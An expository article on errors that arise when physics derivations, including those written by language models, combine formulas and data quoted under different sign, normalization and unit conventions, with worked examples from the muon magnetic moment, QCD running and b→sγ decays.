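# Mixed conventions in physics derivations written by language models: errors from quoted formulas and data

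## What conventions are and when mixing them is an error

Many of the signs, numerical factors and units in physics are matters of choice, called conventions, so physicists often write different formulas for the same phenomenon. Conventions vary between textbooks and papers, and a formula holds only under the conventions it was written with. Someone who copies it correctly into a calculation that uses other conventions can still get a wrong answer. Large language models now write long derivations in theoretical physics and copy formulas into them, so anyone who checks their work has to watch for this error.

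Experienced physicists mixed conventions before language models did. The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, acts as a small magnet, and physicists compare its measured strength with the prediction of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. In *Comment on the sign of the pseudoscalar pole contribution*, Hayakawa and Kinoshita corrected a term of the prediction that they had earlier published with the wrong sign. Their calculation used the Levi-Civita tensor, an array of +1s, −1s and 0s that keeps track of the order of the four spacetime directions. Multiplying two copies and summing over all the components gives −24 in relativistic spacetime, but FORM, the algebra program they used for this step, has a built-in rule that gives +24. The rule is correct within FORM, where the tensor is imaginary according to a note in *Pion pole contribution to hadronic light-by-light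 scattering and muon anomalous magnetic moment*, and two factors of $i$ would account for the change of sign. Hayakawa and Kinoshita's tensor was real, so the rule turned a contribution of $+55.6\times10^{-11}$ into $-55.6\times10^{-11}$. They looked for the mistake after Knecht and Nyffeler, in *Hadronic light-by-light corrections to the muon g-2*, found a contribution of the same size with the opposite sign. Correcting the sign reduced the gap between measurement and prediction from 2.6 to 1.6 standard deviations.

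A *convention* is a free choice of sign, normalization, unit or definition that changes how formulas look but not what anyone measures. Whether the Levi-Civita tensor is real or imaginary is a convention. A *quoted input* is a formula or number that a derivation takes from a document or from a model's memory without deriving it. A *mixed-convention error* is a wrong result caused by using a quoted input under conventions in which it does not hold. The muon calculation lacked a *conversion rule*, the substitution that rewrites a formula from one convention into another. Hayakawa and Kinoshita supplied one by writing out all 24 terms of the product of the two Levi-Civita tensors, with a minus sign in front.

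A language model samples each token (a word or part of one) from a probability distribution that depends on the preceding text and on its training. A formula it quotes therefore comes either from a document in that text or from patterns learned across many sources. In the second case, the formula may come without a statement of the conventions it uses.

### Seven choices that matter most

*A resource for signs and Feynman diagrams of the Standard Model* (Romão and Silva, 2012) tabulates the sign choices of close to 40 books and reviews. The works fall into ten patterns, even though the list is restricted to one metric signature and one way of writing the propagator (the formula for a particle travelling between two points). Sources also differ in conventions other than signs. *Agentic Diagrammatica* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026) points out that one particle physics calculation may have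 to follow half a dozen conventions at once, and that sources often don't state which ones they use.

The *metric signature* determines whether time or space enters the spacetime interval with a plus sign. It also affects the sign of squared momenta, so a particle of mass $m$ has $p^2=m^2$ under (+,-,-,-) and $p^2=-m^2$ under (-,+,+,+). Factors of 2π come from writing a field as a sum of waves, and authors put them in different places. A spinor is the set of components that describes a particle such as the electron, and its overall size is a matter of convention. The covariant derivative $D_\mu$ is the ordinary derivative plus a term for the force on the particle, with coupling strength $g$. The sign of that term is also a matter of convention. The term contains the generators $T^a$, matrices that describe how the force acts on the particle's charges. Multiplying every generator by √2 requires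 dividing $g$ by √2.

The choice of units for electric charge determines whether a factor of 4π appears in Coulomb's law or in Maxwell's equations. The fine-structure constant α is about 1/137 in both systems, so with ħ = c = 1 the charge $e$ is about 0.30 if the factor is in Coulomb's law and 0.085 if it is in Maxwell's equations. The *renormalization scheme* is the rule for which finite parts to remove along with the infinities in a quantum field theory calculation, so it determines what a mass or coupling means.

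Most of the books in the table are textbooks on particle physics or quantum field theory, including Peskin and Schroeder's *An Introduction to Quantum Field Theory* and Weinberg's *The Quantum Theory of Fields*. The exceptions are Landau and Lifshitz's *The Classical Theory of Fields* and Lance Dixon's 1996 lectures on scattering amplitudes.

| Choice | One option, and who uses it | Another option, and who uses it |
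|---|---|---|
| Metric signature | (+,-,-,-): Peskin and Schroeder; most of particle physics | (-,+,+,+): Weinberg; Srednicki; most of gravitational physics |
| Fourier factors of 2π | $d^3p/(2\pi)^3$ in the expansion of a field: Peskin and Schroeder | $d^3p/(2\pi)^{3/2}$: Weinberg |
| Spinor normalization | $\bar u u=2m$: Peskin and Schroeder | $\bar u u=1$: Bjorken and Drell |
| Sign in the covariant derivative | $\partial_\mu+igW^a_\mu T^a$: Griffiths; Halzen and Martin; Mandl and Shaw | $\partial_\mu-igW^a_\mu T^a$: Peskin and Schroeder; Cheng and Li; Zee |
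| Normalization of generators | $\mathrm{Tr}(T^aT^b)=\tfrac12\delta^{ab}$: Peskin and Schroeder | $\mathrm{Tr}(T^aT^b)=\delta^{ab}$: Dixon's lectures |
| Units of electric charge (with ħ = c = 1) | Heaviside–Lorentz, $\alpha=e^2/4\pi$: Peskin and Schroeder | Gaussian, $\alpha=e^2$: Landau and Lifshitz |
| Renormalization scheme | MS-bar, which subtracts the infinity and a fixed constant: most calculations of the strong force | On-shell, in which the mass is that of a freely moving particle: precision quantum electrodynamics |

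Textbooks that share one convention may differ in others. Srednicki and Weinberg use the same metric signature, but Romão and Silva could convert only Srednicki's formulas into their own by reversing the sign of the metric and of quantities that depend on it, such as $p^2$. Weinberg's formulas also differ by factors of $i$ and 2π and in the form of the term for a freely moving fermion, and Romão and Silva did not make that comparison. A change of signature can also introduce factors other than minus signs. In *Spontaneous growth of spinor fields in gravity* (2018), it multiplies the matrices of the Dirac equation, the equation for the electron, by $i$. Differences can also accumulate when several conventions affect the same formula. *Light-Gravitino Production at Hadron Colliders* compares textbook expressions for a quark absorbing a gluon, the carrier of the strong force, and finds the prefactors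 $-ig_s$, $ig_s$ and $g_s$, each correct within its own textbook's conventions.

### What a convention can and cannot change

The choice of convention can change the intermediate quantities in a calculation, but it doesn't change measurable results such as decay rates, lifetimes, scattering probabilities or detector readings. *Automate the geometric SMEFT at dimension eight* (2026) provides an example. Its covariant derivative has the opposite sign to the default in FeynRules, a program that derives the rules for particle interactions. Reversing both that sign and the sign of the force field leaves the derivative and every Standard Model prediction unchanged, but it reverses the sign of the field strength, the quantity that generalizes the electric and magnetic fields. A term with an odd number of field strengths then needs a coefficient of the opposite sign to describe the same physics,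 so copying the coefficient without the convention changes the theory.

The sign of a single coupling is thus a convention, and so is the normalization of a field. Romão and Silva mention a textbook that Silva co-wrote, whose conventions make one of the Standard Model's couplings negative. They call this unusual but irrelevant, because that coupling never appears by itself in the rules for calculations. The sign of an individual Feynman diagram, which represents one term of a calculation, also varies from book to book. But the relative sign of two terms is physical, because it determines whether they add or cancel. The muon error mattered because the pion term had the wrong sign relative to the rest of the sum.

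Even when a quantity is measurable, the sign printed for it can depend on a convention. A particle's electric dipole moment is a slight separation of charge along its spin axis, and an experiment could establish which way it points. But the sign of the symbol $d_f$ that represents it also depends on how the equations are written. *Electric Dipole Moments in Natural Supersymmetry* (2016) explains that if the term containing $d_f$ keeps its form while the covariant derivative changes sign, $d_f$ changes sign too. The paper's results agree with earlier ones except for the sign in some cases, and it adds that the literature does not always state its sign conventions. When two papers leave them out, a reader cannot tell from the printed values whether the papers disagree about physics.

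### The test of consistency

A derivation's conventions are consistent if a single assignment of conventions makes all its equations true. An assignment fixes each row of the table and any other free choice the equations involve. To apply the test, a checker works out which assignments make each equation true, then looks for one that works for all of them.

The simplest failure involves two equations. If a derivation uses $p^2=m^2$ in one line and $p^2=-m^2$ in another for the same particle, each is true under some signature, but no signature makes both true unless the mass is zero. Most failures are harder to see because they run through linked choices. *On one-loop corrections in the standard model effective field theory* (2015) starts from a covariant derivative with a plus sign and notes that this fixes the sign inside the field strength. The reason is a short calculation. Apply $D_\mu=\partial_\mu+igW^a_\mu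 T^a$ and $D_\nu$ in one order, then in the other, and subtract. With the usual rule for generators, $[T^a,T^b]=if^{abc}T^c$, the result is $igT^a$ times

$$W^a_{\mu\nu}=\partial_\mu W^a_\nu-\partial_\nu W^a_\mu-g f^{abc}W^b_\mu W^c_\nu .$$

A minus sign in $D_\mu$ gives a plus sign in front of the last term of the field strength. A derivation that takes $D_\mu$ from Griffiths and the field strength from Peskin and Schroeder therefore combines two formulas that are each correct in their own book but inconsistent with each other. Reversing the sign of the generators would make them consistent, but only if the derivation never uses the rule for $[T^a,T^b]$ in its usual form.

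The test applies to the equations, regardless of which conventions the author declares. A paper that states no conventions can pass, since a common assignment may exist without being written down, and a paper that lists its conventions at the start can still fail because of a later equation. Romão and Silva used a version of the test to decide which books to include. They left out references that make one sign choice in one part of the Lagrangian (the formula that defines the theory) and a different choice elsewhere. One of the works they kept gives the four-gluon vertex on two different pages, and they agree with only one of the two versions. They do not say whether the discrepancy is a mixed convention or a misprint.

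A correct final answer does not prove that a derivation uses its conventions consistently. In 1985, Kinoshita and two colleagues published a calculation of the pion term in the muon's anomalous magnetic moment and correctly found it to be positive. Hayakawa and Kinoshita later found that the calculation contained two sign errors that happened to cancel, one from the antisymmetric tensor in the algebra program FORM and one from another part of the calculation. A later paper had corrected only the second error, so its published answer had the wrong sign.

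### Where shorthand ends and error begins

Physicists often leave factors out of formulas, which is harmless as long as all the equations in the derivation can hold together. Setting ħ = c = 1 adds two equations that are consistent with the rest, and a reader can restore the missing factors at the end by checking the units. It becomes an error when one line sets $c=1$ and the next inserts a value in metres and seconds. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists this mixing of SI and natural units among the errors models make.

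Dropping a constant is legitimate when it cancels. Calculations with gauge fields involve "ghosts", mathematical stand-ins that never appear as real particles, and their overall sign varies between books. Romão and Silva observe that this sign drops out of every physical result, so it needs no conversion. Conventions also differ for hypercharge, $Y$, a quantity that helps to determine a particle's electric charge $Q$. Some authors write $Q=T_3+Y$ and others $Q=T_3+Y/2$, where $T_3$ is the particle's charge under the weak force. The difference doesn't affect formulas that contain only $Q$, but it does affect tables of $Y$ values. The left-handed electron has $T_3=-\tfrac12$ and, under $Q=T_3+Y$, $Y=-\tfrac12$, which gives the correct charge of −1. Using the same $Y$ in $Q=T_3+Y/2$ gives an incorrect charge of −3/4.

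So the same convention can be safe to ignore in one place and cause an error a page later, depending on whether what was left out still cancels. Differences in lettering never cause this kind of error. *Spinorial quasilocal mass for spacetimes with negative cosmological constant* (2025) lists its departures from Penrose and Rindler's standard monographs on spinors. They include a switch from uppercase Latin to Greek letters, which changes no numbers, and a factor of √2 in the formula that converts a vector to spinor form, which changes many numbers.

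Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, had to draw a similar line to grade models on 75 problems in quantum field theory. They told the grading model to accept relabelled indices and unsimplified forms but to reject answers that depart from a prescribed normalization. An answer in another normalization may be physically correct, but it is still wrong if the problem specified one, so a problem's stipulations belong among the equations that the test has to satisfy.

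### Three faults that look alike

A wrong sign or a stray factor of 2 in a model's derivation can come from any of three faults, and each needs a different fix.

The error in the muon calculation is that a formula was copied from a source with different conventions and not converted. The formula and the source are both correct, and a rule exists for converting between the conventions. A checker who finds the source and identifies its conventions can correct the derivation without redoing the physics.

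*Reversion to a default* is a model's return to a familiar textbook convention after a different one has been specified. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, in *vibe physics*, his account of supervising the model Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation, complains that it kept going back to textbook conventions even when he made it write down the ones in use. If a model reverts halfway through a derivation, the lines before and after the switch disagree, which is a mixed-convention error. A derivation that uses the default from the first line may be self-consistent and conflict only with the conventions stated in the problem. Since the default may not come from any outside document, tracing sources will not help much, and the checker has to compare each line with the specified convention.

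Copying a formula from a different physical system is not a mixed-convention error, though it can look like one. In Schwartz's project, the central formula turned out to have been copied unmodified from another system. Such a formula can even pass the consistency test, because its conventions may exactly match those around it. But no change of signs, units or normalizations makes it correct for the new system, so the right formula has to be derived. A checker should therefore first determine whether any conversion rule would repair the formula.

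Copying and reversion are hard to tell apart when a formula comes from a model's memory. A model that recalls a textbook formula in the middle of a derivation with unusual conventions has done both, and there is no citation to check. The published error counts do not make these distinctions either. Liu and colleagues group reversion with recalled formulas that do not apply to the problem, under "strong-prior error", and count a normalization factor lost by oversight as a calculation error. Their strong-prior figures may therefore include formulas from the wrong physical system and omit some convention errors.

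## How a mismatched formula changes the result

A physicist who knows the conventions of a formula can usually derive the conversion rule from a quantity whose value doesn't depend on the convention. They write that quantity in both conventions, set the two expressions equal and solve for the symbols that differ. They then need to substitute throughout the quoted formula, including in symbols defined in terms of the altered ones, because missing one can make the result as wrong as not converting at all.

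### Deriving a conversion rule

Suppose one source writes the covariant derivative for electromagnetism as $\partial_\mu+ieQA_\mu$ and another writes $\partial_\mu-ie'QA'_\mu$, where $A_\mu$ is the photon field and $Q$ is the particle's charge in units of $e$. Both describe the same force on the same particle, so $eA_\mu=-e'A'_\mu$. A derivation can convert between them by reversing the sign of either the field or the coupling $e$. *Electric Dipole Moments in Natural Supersymmetry* reverses the field and keeps the coupling. For the strong force, *Improved QCD perturbative contributions and power corrections* reverses the coupling, and the substitution $g\to-g$ turns its covariant derivative into the one in textbooks on quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of that force. Reversing both restores the original sign, so a derivation that reverses the field in one place and the coupling in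 another may leave the formula in its original convention.

The rule can now convert a quoted formula. *A Global Likelihood for Precision Constraints and Flavour Anomalies* (2018) writes a particle's extra magnetic interaction as $C\,(\bar\psi\sigma_{\mu\nu}P_R\psi)F^{\mu\nu}$, plus its complex conjugate. The bracket describes the particle and its spin, and $F^{\mu\nu}$ is the electromagnetic field strength. With a plus sign in the covariant derivative, the anomalous magnetic moment is

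$$a=-\frac{4m}{eQ}\,\mathrm{Re}\,C .$$

Reversing $A_\mu$ reverses the field strength, so keeping $C'F'=CF$ requires $C'=-C$, and the formula in the other convention becomes $a=+(4m/eQ)\,\mathrm{Re}\,C'$. Reversing $e$ instead leaves $C$ unchanged but gives the same formula, because $e$ appears in the denominator. A derivation that changes the covariant derivative but keeps the original formula therefore gives the magnetic moment the wrong sign, although its magnitude is correct.

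The same method works for normalizations. *Supersymmetric Theory and Models* (2017) converts the usual hypercharge coupling $g'$ into the coupling $g_1$ of theories that unify the forces. Such theories replace $Y/2$ with a generator $T^0$ whose squares, summed over a generation of particles, give the same total as those of $T_3$. The force is the same, so $g_1T^0=g'Y/2$. Squaring and summing gives

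$$g_1^2=g'^2\,\frac{\sum Y^2}{4\sum T_3^2}=g'^2\,\frac{40/3}{4\times2}=\frac53\,g'^2 .$$

This rule also depends on a convention, because the value 40/3 assumes $Q=T_3+Y/2$. Under $Q=T_3+Y$, every hypercharge is half as large and the sum is 10/3. Putting 10/3 into the same formula gives 5/12 instead of 5/3, because the formula for $Q=T_3+Y$ has no 4 in the denominator.

Changing the metric signature replaces $g_{\mu\nu}$ with $-g_{\mu\nu}$, and the effect on other symbols depends on the position of their indices. The derivative $\partial_\mu$ has a lower index by definition and stays the same. Energy and momentum form a vector $p^\mu$ with an upper index, and lowering that index requires the metric, so $p_\mu$ changes sign. Romão and Silva can therefore convert Srednicki's formulas by reversing the signs of $p^2$ and $\not p$ (the momentum contracted with the Dirac matrices) while leaving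 the term for a freely moving fermion unchanged. The other method is to multiply the Dirac matrices by $i$, and *The locally covariant Dirac field* (2009) notes that this requires removing the factor of $i$ in front of the derivative in the Dirac equation. Both methods are correct, so the signature alone doesn't determine how to convert a formula that contains Dirac matrices.

Someone who works with many sources can avoid a separate conversion rule for each pair. Romão and Silva write each sign in their formulas as a parameter η, equal to +1 or −1, and a reader fills in the values that match a given source. Only four of these parameters appear in the Feynman rules, apart from the ghost sign, which always cancels. If a source doesn't state its covariant derivative, a reader can still work out the electroweak signs from a few of its printed Feynman rules. For example, the coupling of the photon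 to a fermion gives the sign of the electromagnetic term.

Sometimes a quoted formula has to be converted for several differences in convention at once. *Two-component spinor techniques and Feynman rules for quantum field theory and supersymmetry* (2008) compares its list of spinor identities with an earlier list that has the opposite sign for the Levi-Civita tensor and omits a factor of $i$ from the spin matrices. The two lists agree once both differences are taken into account.

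### Metric signature: the energy of a scalar field

A scalar field assigns one number φ to each point in space and time. Its Lagrangian has the same value under either signature,

$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\dot\phi^2-\tfrac12(\nabla\phi)^2-V(\phi),$$

where $\dot\phi$ is the rate of change in time, $\nabla\phi$ the variation in space and $V$ the potential energy. Under (+,-,-,-) it takes the form $\tfrac12g^{\mu\nu}\partial_\mu\phi\,\partial_\nu\phi-V$, and under (-,+,+,+) the first term has a minus sign.

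The energy-momentum tensor $T_{\mu\nu}$ records the density and flow of energy and momentum, and its time-time component $T_{00}$ is the energy density. A text that uses (-,+,+,+) gives

$$T_{\mu\nu}=\partial_\mu\phi\,\partial_\nu\phi+g_{\mu\nu}\mathcal L .$$

In that text $g_{00}=-1$, so the energy density is $\dot\phi^2-\mathcal L$. Converting the formula to (+,-,-,-) reverses the sign of the metric but leaves $\partial_\mu\phi$ and the value of $\mathcal L$ unchanged, so the plus sign in the formula becomes a minus. Copying the formula without that change gives the second line below.

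| | Tensor used under (+,-,-,-) | Energy density $T_{00}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | $\partial_\mu\phi\,\partial_\nu\phi-g_{\mu\nu}\mathcal L$ | $\tfrac12\dot\phi^2+\tfrac12(\nabla\phi)^2+V$ |
| Wrong | $\partial_\mu\phi\,\partial_\nu\phi+g_{\mu\nu}\mathcal L$ | $\tfrac32\dot\phi^2-\tfrac12(\nabla\phi)^2-V$ |

The wrong energy density differs from the correct one by $2\mathcal L$. For a static field, it is the negative of the correct value. A minimum of the potential then looks like a maximum of the energy, and making the field vary more sharply in space seems to lower its energy without limit. The wrong energy also isn't conserved. If the field is uniform in space and obeys its equation of motion, $\ddot\phi=-V'$, the correct density stays constant while the wrong one changes at the rate $-4V'\dot\phi$.

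But the wrong formula sometimes gives the right answer. For a massless wave travelling in one direction with $V=0$, $\dot\phi^2$ equals $(\nabla\phi)^2$, so $\mathcal L$ is zero and the two energy densities agree everywhere. For a wave with mass, $\mathcal L$ averages to zero over a cycle, so the average energies agree. Testing the copied formula on a travelling wave would therefore not reveal the mistake, but testing it on a static field would.

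### Generator normalization: the limit on quark flavours

The strong force becomes weaker at short distances, a property called asymptotic freedom. To lowest order, the sign and speed of the change depend on the one-loop coefficient

$$\beta_0=\tfrac{11}{3}C_A-\tfrac43T_Fn_f ,$$

where $n_f$ is the number of quark types, or flavours. The force has asymptotic freedom as long as $\beta_0$ is positive. The number $T_F$ is the normalization of the generators for quarks, defined by $\mathrm{Tr}(T^aT^b)=T_F\delta^{ab}$, and $C_A$ is the corresponding factor for gluons.

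*Partons, Factorization and Resummation, TASI95* lists the usual values, $T_F=\tfrac12$ and $C_A=N$, where $N=3$ is the number of colours (the charges of the strong force). With these values, the one-loop coefficient of the QCD beta function is $11-\tfrac23n_f$, which reaches zero at 16.5 flavours. If a derivation keeps $C_A=3$ but takes $T_F=1$ from a source with the other normalization, the coefficient becomes $11-\tfrac43n_f$, and asymptotic freedom appears to end at 8.25 flavours.

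The conversion rule follows from keeping the product $gT^a$ fixed when the generators grow by a factor of √2. *Group-Variation Equations for the Coefficients in the 1/N Expansions of Physical Quantities* applies the same argument to the structure constants $f_{abc}$, the numbers in the rule for $[T^a,T^b]$. Dividing them by √2 multiplies $g$ by √2, because experiments measure only the product. $T_F$ and $C_A$ are quadratic in the generators, so the larger generators double both, and $T_F=1$ must be used with $C_A=6$. The coefficient is then $22-\tfrac43n_f$, which again reaches zero at $n_f=16.5$.

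*Group theory factors for Feynman diagrams* makes this link explicit by including a common factor η, which the reader sets, in $C_A$ and the equivalent factors for other particles. The quark factor $C_F$ also depends on the normalization. *A Study of Nucleon Spin Struture from Quantum Chromodynamics* writes it as $T_F(N^2-1)/N$, so for three colours it is 4/3 in the usual normalization and 8/3 in the other. The ratio $C_A/T_F$ for three colours is 6 in any consistent normalization, but 3 in the mixed derivation.

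The wrong limit of 8.25 is easy to recognize as wrong, but many calculations never compute it. There are six known flavours, for which the correct coefficient is 7 and the mixed one is 3. Both are positive, so the derivation still concludes that the force weakens at short distances, and only the speed is wrong. The effect on the coupling $\alpha_s=g^2/4\pi$ follows from the one-loop formula

$$\frac1{\alpha_s(\mu)}=\frac1{\alpha_s(\mu_0)}+\frac{\beta_0}{2\pi}\ln\frac{\mu}{\mu_0} .$$

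If the strong coupling is calculated from its measured value of about 0.118 at 91 GeV, using five quark flavours and leaving out the heavy top quark, the correct coefficient gives 0.088 at 1,000 GeV. The mixed coefficient gives 0.099, which is 13% too high but not obviously wrong.

Converting the group factors but not the coupling causes a different error. With $C_A=6$, $T_F=1$ and an unconverted starting value of 0.118, the flavour limit is correctly 16.5, but the coupling at 1,000 GeV comes out as 0.070. Halving the starting value to 0.059, as the conversion requires, gives 0.044 at 1,000 GeV, which is 0.088 in the usual normalization. Checking the flavour limit can therefore reveal a mismatch between $C_A$ and $T_F$, but not whether the coupling uses the same normalization as they do.

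Conversion factors differ between sources. In the textbook *Fields*, the normalization of the coupling depends on which matrices appear in the trace in the Lagrangian. Switching from the $N\times N$ matrices to those that act on gluons multiplies $g^2$ by $2N$, which is 6 for three colours.

### Relative sign: the photon dipole coefficient

In quantum mechanics, the rate of a process is proportional to the square of the sum of the amplitudes for all the ways it can happen. Suppose the known contribution to an amplitude is 1 and a new particle adds 0.1. The rate is then $(1+0.1)^2=1.21$ times the original. If the new coupling is copied from a source whose covariant derivative has the opposite sign, and the contribution depends on an odd power of that coupling, the contribution becomes −0.1. The rate is then $(1-0.1)^2=0.81$ times the original, a 19% decrease instead of a 21% increase. For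 a contribution of relative size $r$, the two results differ by $4r$ times the original rate, so the wrong sign on a 1% contribution causes an error of 4% of the original rate.

This can happen in calculations of a rare decay in which a bottom quark turns into a strange quark and a photon, written $b\to s\gamma$. Physicists use it to look for undiscovered particles. They describe the decay with a photon dipole coefficient $C_7$, which multiplies the operator

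$$O_7=\frac{e}{16\pi^2}\,m_b\,(\bar s\sigma^{\mu\nu}P_Rb)\,F_{\mu\nu} .$$

*Real and Complex Singlet-Scalar Benchmarks with a Vector-Like Down Quark* (2026) gives the Standard Model value of $C_7$ as about −0.30. Like $C$ in the magnetic moment formula, $C_7$ changes sign when the photon field does.

For example, we can take a hypothetical particle that contributes −0.03 in the same convention as the −0.30, and keep only the part of the rate proportional to $C_7^2$.

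| | Known part | New part | Total $C_7$ | Rate relative to the Standard Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −0.30 | −0.03 | −0.33 | 1.21 |
| New part copied from the opposite convention | −0.30 | +0.03 | −0.27 | 0.81 |

The conventions that lead to this mistake are all in common use. *A Global Likelihood for Precision Constraints and Flavour Anomalies* calls the sign of the covariant derivative a "frequently overlooked" ambiguity. It adds that the usual sign of $C_7$ assumes the derivative $\partial_\mu+ieQA_\mu$, which is standard in research on quark decays but differs from several textbooks. One of these is Peskin and Schroeder, which has a minus sign in the electromagnetic term, according to Romão and Silva. A model that quotes −0.30 from a paper on quark decays and calculates the new particle's effect with Peskin and Schroeder's rules will get 0.81 unless it converts one to match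 the other.

Gluons have a similar dipole coefficient, $C_8$, which contributes to the photon decay through the strong force. The 2026 paper on the vector-like quark uses a parameter ξ for the overall sign of its new contributions and notes that the ratio of the new parts of $C_7$ and $C_8$ doesn't depend on ξ, which is true when ξ multiplies both. But the photon and gluon terms in the covariant derivative have separate signs, and reversing only the gluon term's sign reverses the sign of $C_8$ relative to $C_7$. *Improved QCD perturbative contributions and power corrections* describes how this could arise, since the standard coefficients correspond to plus signs for both terms while QCD textbooks usually have a minus sign for gluons.

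The rate of $b\to s\gamma$ doesn't reveal the sign of $C_7$. *Determining the sign of the b -> s gamma amplitude* explains that the sign can be tested with a decay in which the quark produces a pair of charged leptons instead of a photon. In that decay, $C_7$ interferes with a coefficient $C_9$, whose operator contains no photon field. The measured rate disfavours theories that reverse the sign of $C_7$ and leave $C_9$ almost unchanged. Converting the whole calculation to the other sign convention doesn't affect this test, because the photon's coupling to the leptons changes sign along with $C_7$. But if a derivation copies $C_7$ from a source that uses the other convention and doesn't convert it, the interference changes sign, and the derivation unintentionally describes one of the disfavoured theories.

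### Four kinds of damage

The size of a mixed-convention error depends on what the mismatch does to the amplitude and on how often the affected symbol appears.

| Damage to the amplitude | Typical cause | Effect on a rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overall sign | A sign that every term shares | None |
| Relative sign | A sign that only some terms contain | Interference reverses, as in 1.21 → 0.81 |
| Factors of √2 or 2 | Coupling and generators from different normalizations | A factor of 2 for each power of $g$ in the amplitude |
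| Powers of 2π | Parts of a field's expansion from different books | $(2\pi)^6\approx61{,}500$ for one exchanged particle |

A wrong overall sign doesn't affect a rate, but it matters when the sign is itself the answer, as it is for the energy of a static field or the direction of a force. It can also cause errors later, when the result is added to another contribution and the overall sign becomes a relative one. In *Charged and Neutral $\bar B_{u,d,s} \to \gamma$ Form Factors* (2021), the form factors, functions that describe how a composite particle emits a photon, change sign with the photon term of the covariant derivative, while the decay rate stays the same. The paper keeps the sign visible as a parameter because readers need it when they combine its results with other work.

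A wrong relative sign on one term shifts the sum by twice that term. For the pion term in the muon's magnetic moment, the shift was $2\times55.6\times10^{-11}$. The other terms may still be correct. In *Comment on the Pion Pole Part of the Light-by-Light Contribution*, Bijnens traced a sign mistake in his own group's calculation and found that it affected only the pion term and a related one. Hayakawa and Kinoshita also had to reverse some of their terms and keep others, so reversing the sign of the total would not have corrected either result.

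The error from a mismatched coupling convention grows with the number of couplings in the amplitude. The lowest-order amplitude for two gluons scattering contains $g^2$, so a coupling that is too large by a factor of √2 makes the rate four times too high. Producing one more gluon adds a power of $g$ to the amplitude and makes the rate eight times too high, so dividing by 4 would correct the first process but not this one.

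A field's expansion in waves contains operators that add or remove a particle, and the power of 2π in front of the expansion has to match the rule for exchanging the order of these operators. Weinberg's $1/(2\pi)^{3/2}$ goes with a rule that contains no 2π, and Peskin and Schroeder's $1/(2\pi)^3$ goes with one that contains $(2\pi)^3$. Combining Weinberg's expansion with Peskin and Schroeder's rule makes the propagator too large by a factor of $(2\pi)^3$, or about 248. When two particles interact by exchanging one such particle, the amplitude is wrong by that factor and the rate by its square.

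Checking units catches some normalization errors, but not errors in the factors in the table, which are pure numbers. It can catch an error in spinor normalization, which involves a mass. Menzo and colleagues calculate the decay rate of a spinless particle of mass $M$ into a fermion and its antiparticle. For very light fermions, the rate is $(g_S^2+g_P^2)M/8\pi$, where $g_S$ and $g_P$ are the two possible couplings. Their formula assumes $\bar uu=2m$, where $m$ is the fermion mass. Using spinors with $\bar uu=1$ would divide the result by $4m^2$, so the rate would have the wrong units and grow without limit as $m$ goes to zero.

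### When a mismatch cancels

A wrong sign cancels if every term in the result contains the affected symbol an even number of times. When two electrons exchange a photon, the photon's coupling appears once at each end, so a consistently reversed sign has no effect. A wrong normalization cancels if the result contains only a combination that is the same in either convention, such as $gT^a$, and both factors come from the same source.

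In the decay that Menzo and colleagues work through, the result depends on whether one or both spin-sum factors come from another convention. The sum over spins multiplies $\not p_1+m$ for the fermion by $\not p_2-m$ for the antifermion. In Srednicki's conventions, both momentum terms have the opposite sign. Copying both factors from Srednicki into a (+,-,-,-) calculation doesn't change the result here, because the nonzero terms contain either two momenta or none. With just the coupling $g_S$, the sum is still $2g_S^2(M^2-4m^2)$. If only the antifermion factor comes from Srednicki, the sum becomes $-2g_S^2M^2$, which is visibly wrong because a sum of squared amplitudes can't be negative.

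The gluon sign in *Charged and Neutral $\bar B_{u,d,s} \to \gamma$ Form Factors* also cancels from the final results. It enters through the quark propagator and through functions that describe how two quarks and a gluon share momentum, and it cancels only if both use the same sign. If someone reuses the propagator but takes the functions from a paper with the opposite sign, the cancellation fails.

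Two mismatches can also cancel under some conditions and fail under others. In the scalar-field example, suppose a derivation under (+,-,-,-) copies not only the energy-momentum tensor from the (-,+,+,+) text but also the Lagrangian, $-\tfrac12g^{\mu\nu}\partial_\mu\phi\,\partial_\nu\phi-V$. The energy density is then

$$T_{00}=\tfrac12\dot\phi^2+\tfrac12(\nabla\phi)^2-V .$$

The kinetic and gradient terms are now correct, but the potential still has the wrong sign. The result is therefore right for a massless field with no potential, but wrong if the field has a mass.

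## Numbers taken from data tables

A number in a table comes with only a unit, whereas a formula's signs and factors may show its conventions. Readers often have to look up a formula in a different article to find out exactly what the number means. Particle physicists usually take such numbers from the *Review of Particle Physics*, a reference work by an international collaboration called the Particle Data Group. The 2026 edition has 118 review articles, according to the Marietta Blau Institute for Particle Physics' *Review of Particle Physics 2026* (2026). Volume 1 contains the summary tables and 96 of the reviews, and Volume 2 contains the other 22 and the listings, which record individual measurements. A value and its definition can therefore be in different articles or even different volumes.

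### How the Particle Data Group declares definitions

The definitions of a table's values are sometimes in a note above it. The Particle Data Group's *Quarks* (2024) begins with a note that covers all the masses below it. The masses of the three lightest quarks are in the MS-bar scheme at a scale of 2 GeV. The charm and bottom masses are also in MS-bar, but each is at a scale equal to that quark's mass. The top quark's mass comes from the tracks and energies of its decay products, and the note refers readers to another review for details. The table lists 172.57, 162.5 and 172.4 GeV for the top quark, under different definitions.

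Other entries have footnotes. Takahashi (2026), the group's latest summary table for the force carriers and the Higgs boson, gives the Z boson's mass as 91.1879 ± 0.0020 GeV, followed by a footnote letter. Physicists usually define this mass by fitting a standard resonance curve to collision data. Defining it by the pole of the propagator (the point where the propagator becomes infinite) gives a value about 34 MeV lower, which is 17 times the stated uncertainty.

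Each review states its own conventions, which may not hold in the rest of the book. *Quantum Chromodynamics* (Huston, Rabbertz and Zanderighi, 2023) writes the quark–gluon term of the Lagrangian with a minus sign, which corresponds to a plus sign in the covariant derivative. *Quark Masses* (Barnett, Lellouch and Manohar, 2024) writes the covariant derivative with a minus sign, as $\partial_\mu-igA_\mu$. Someone who takes one formula from each review therefore mixes conventions, even though both formulas come from the same book.

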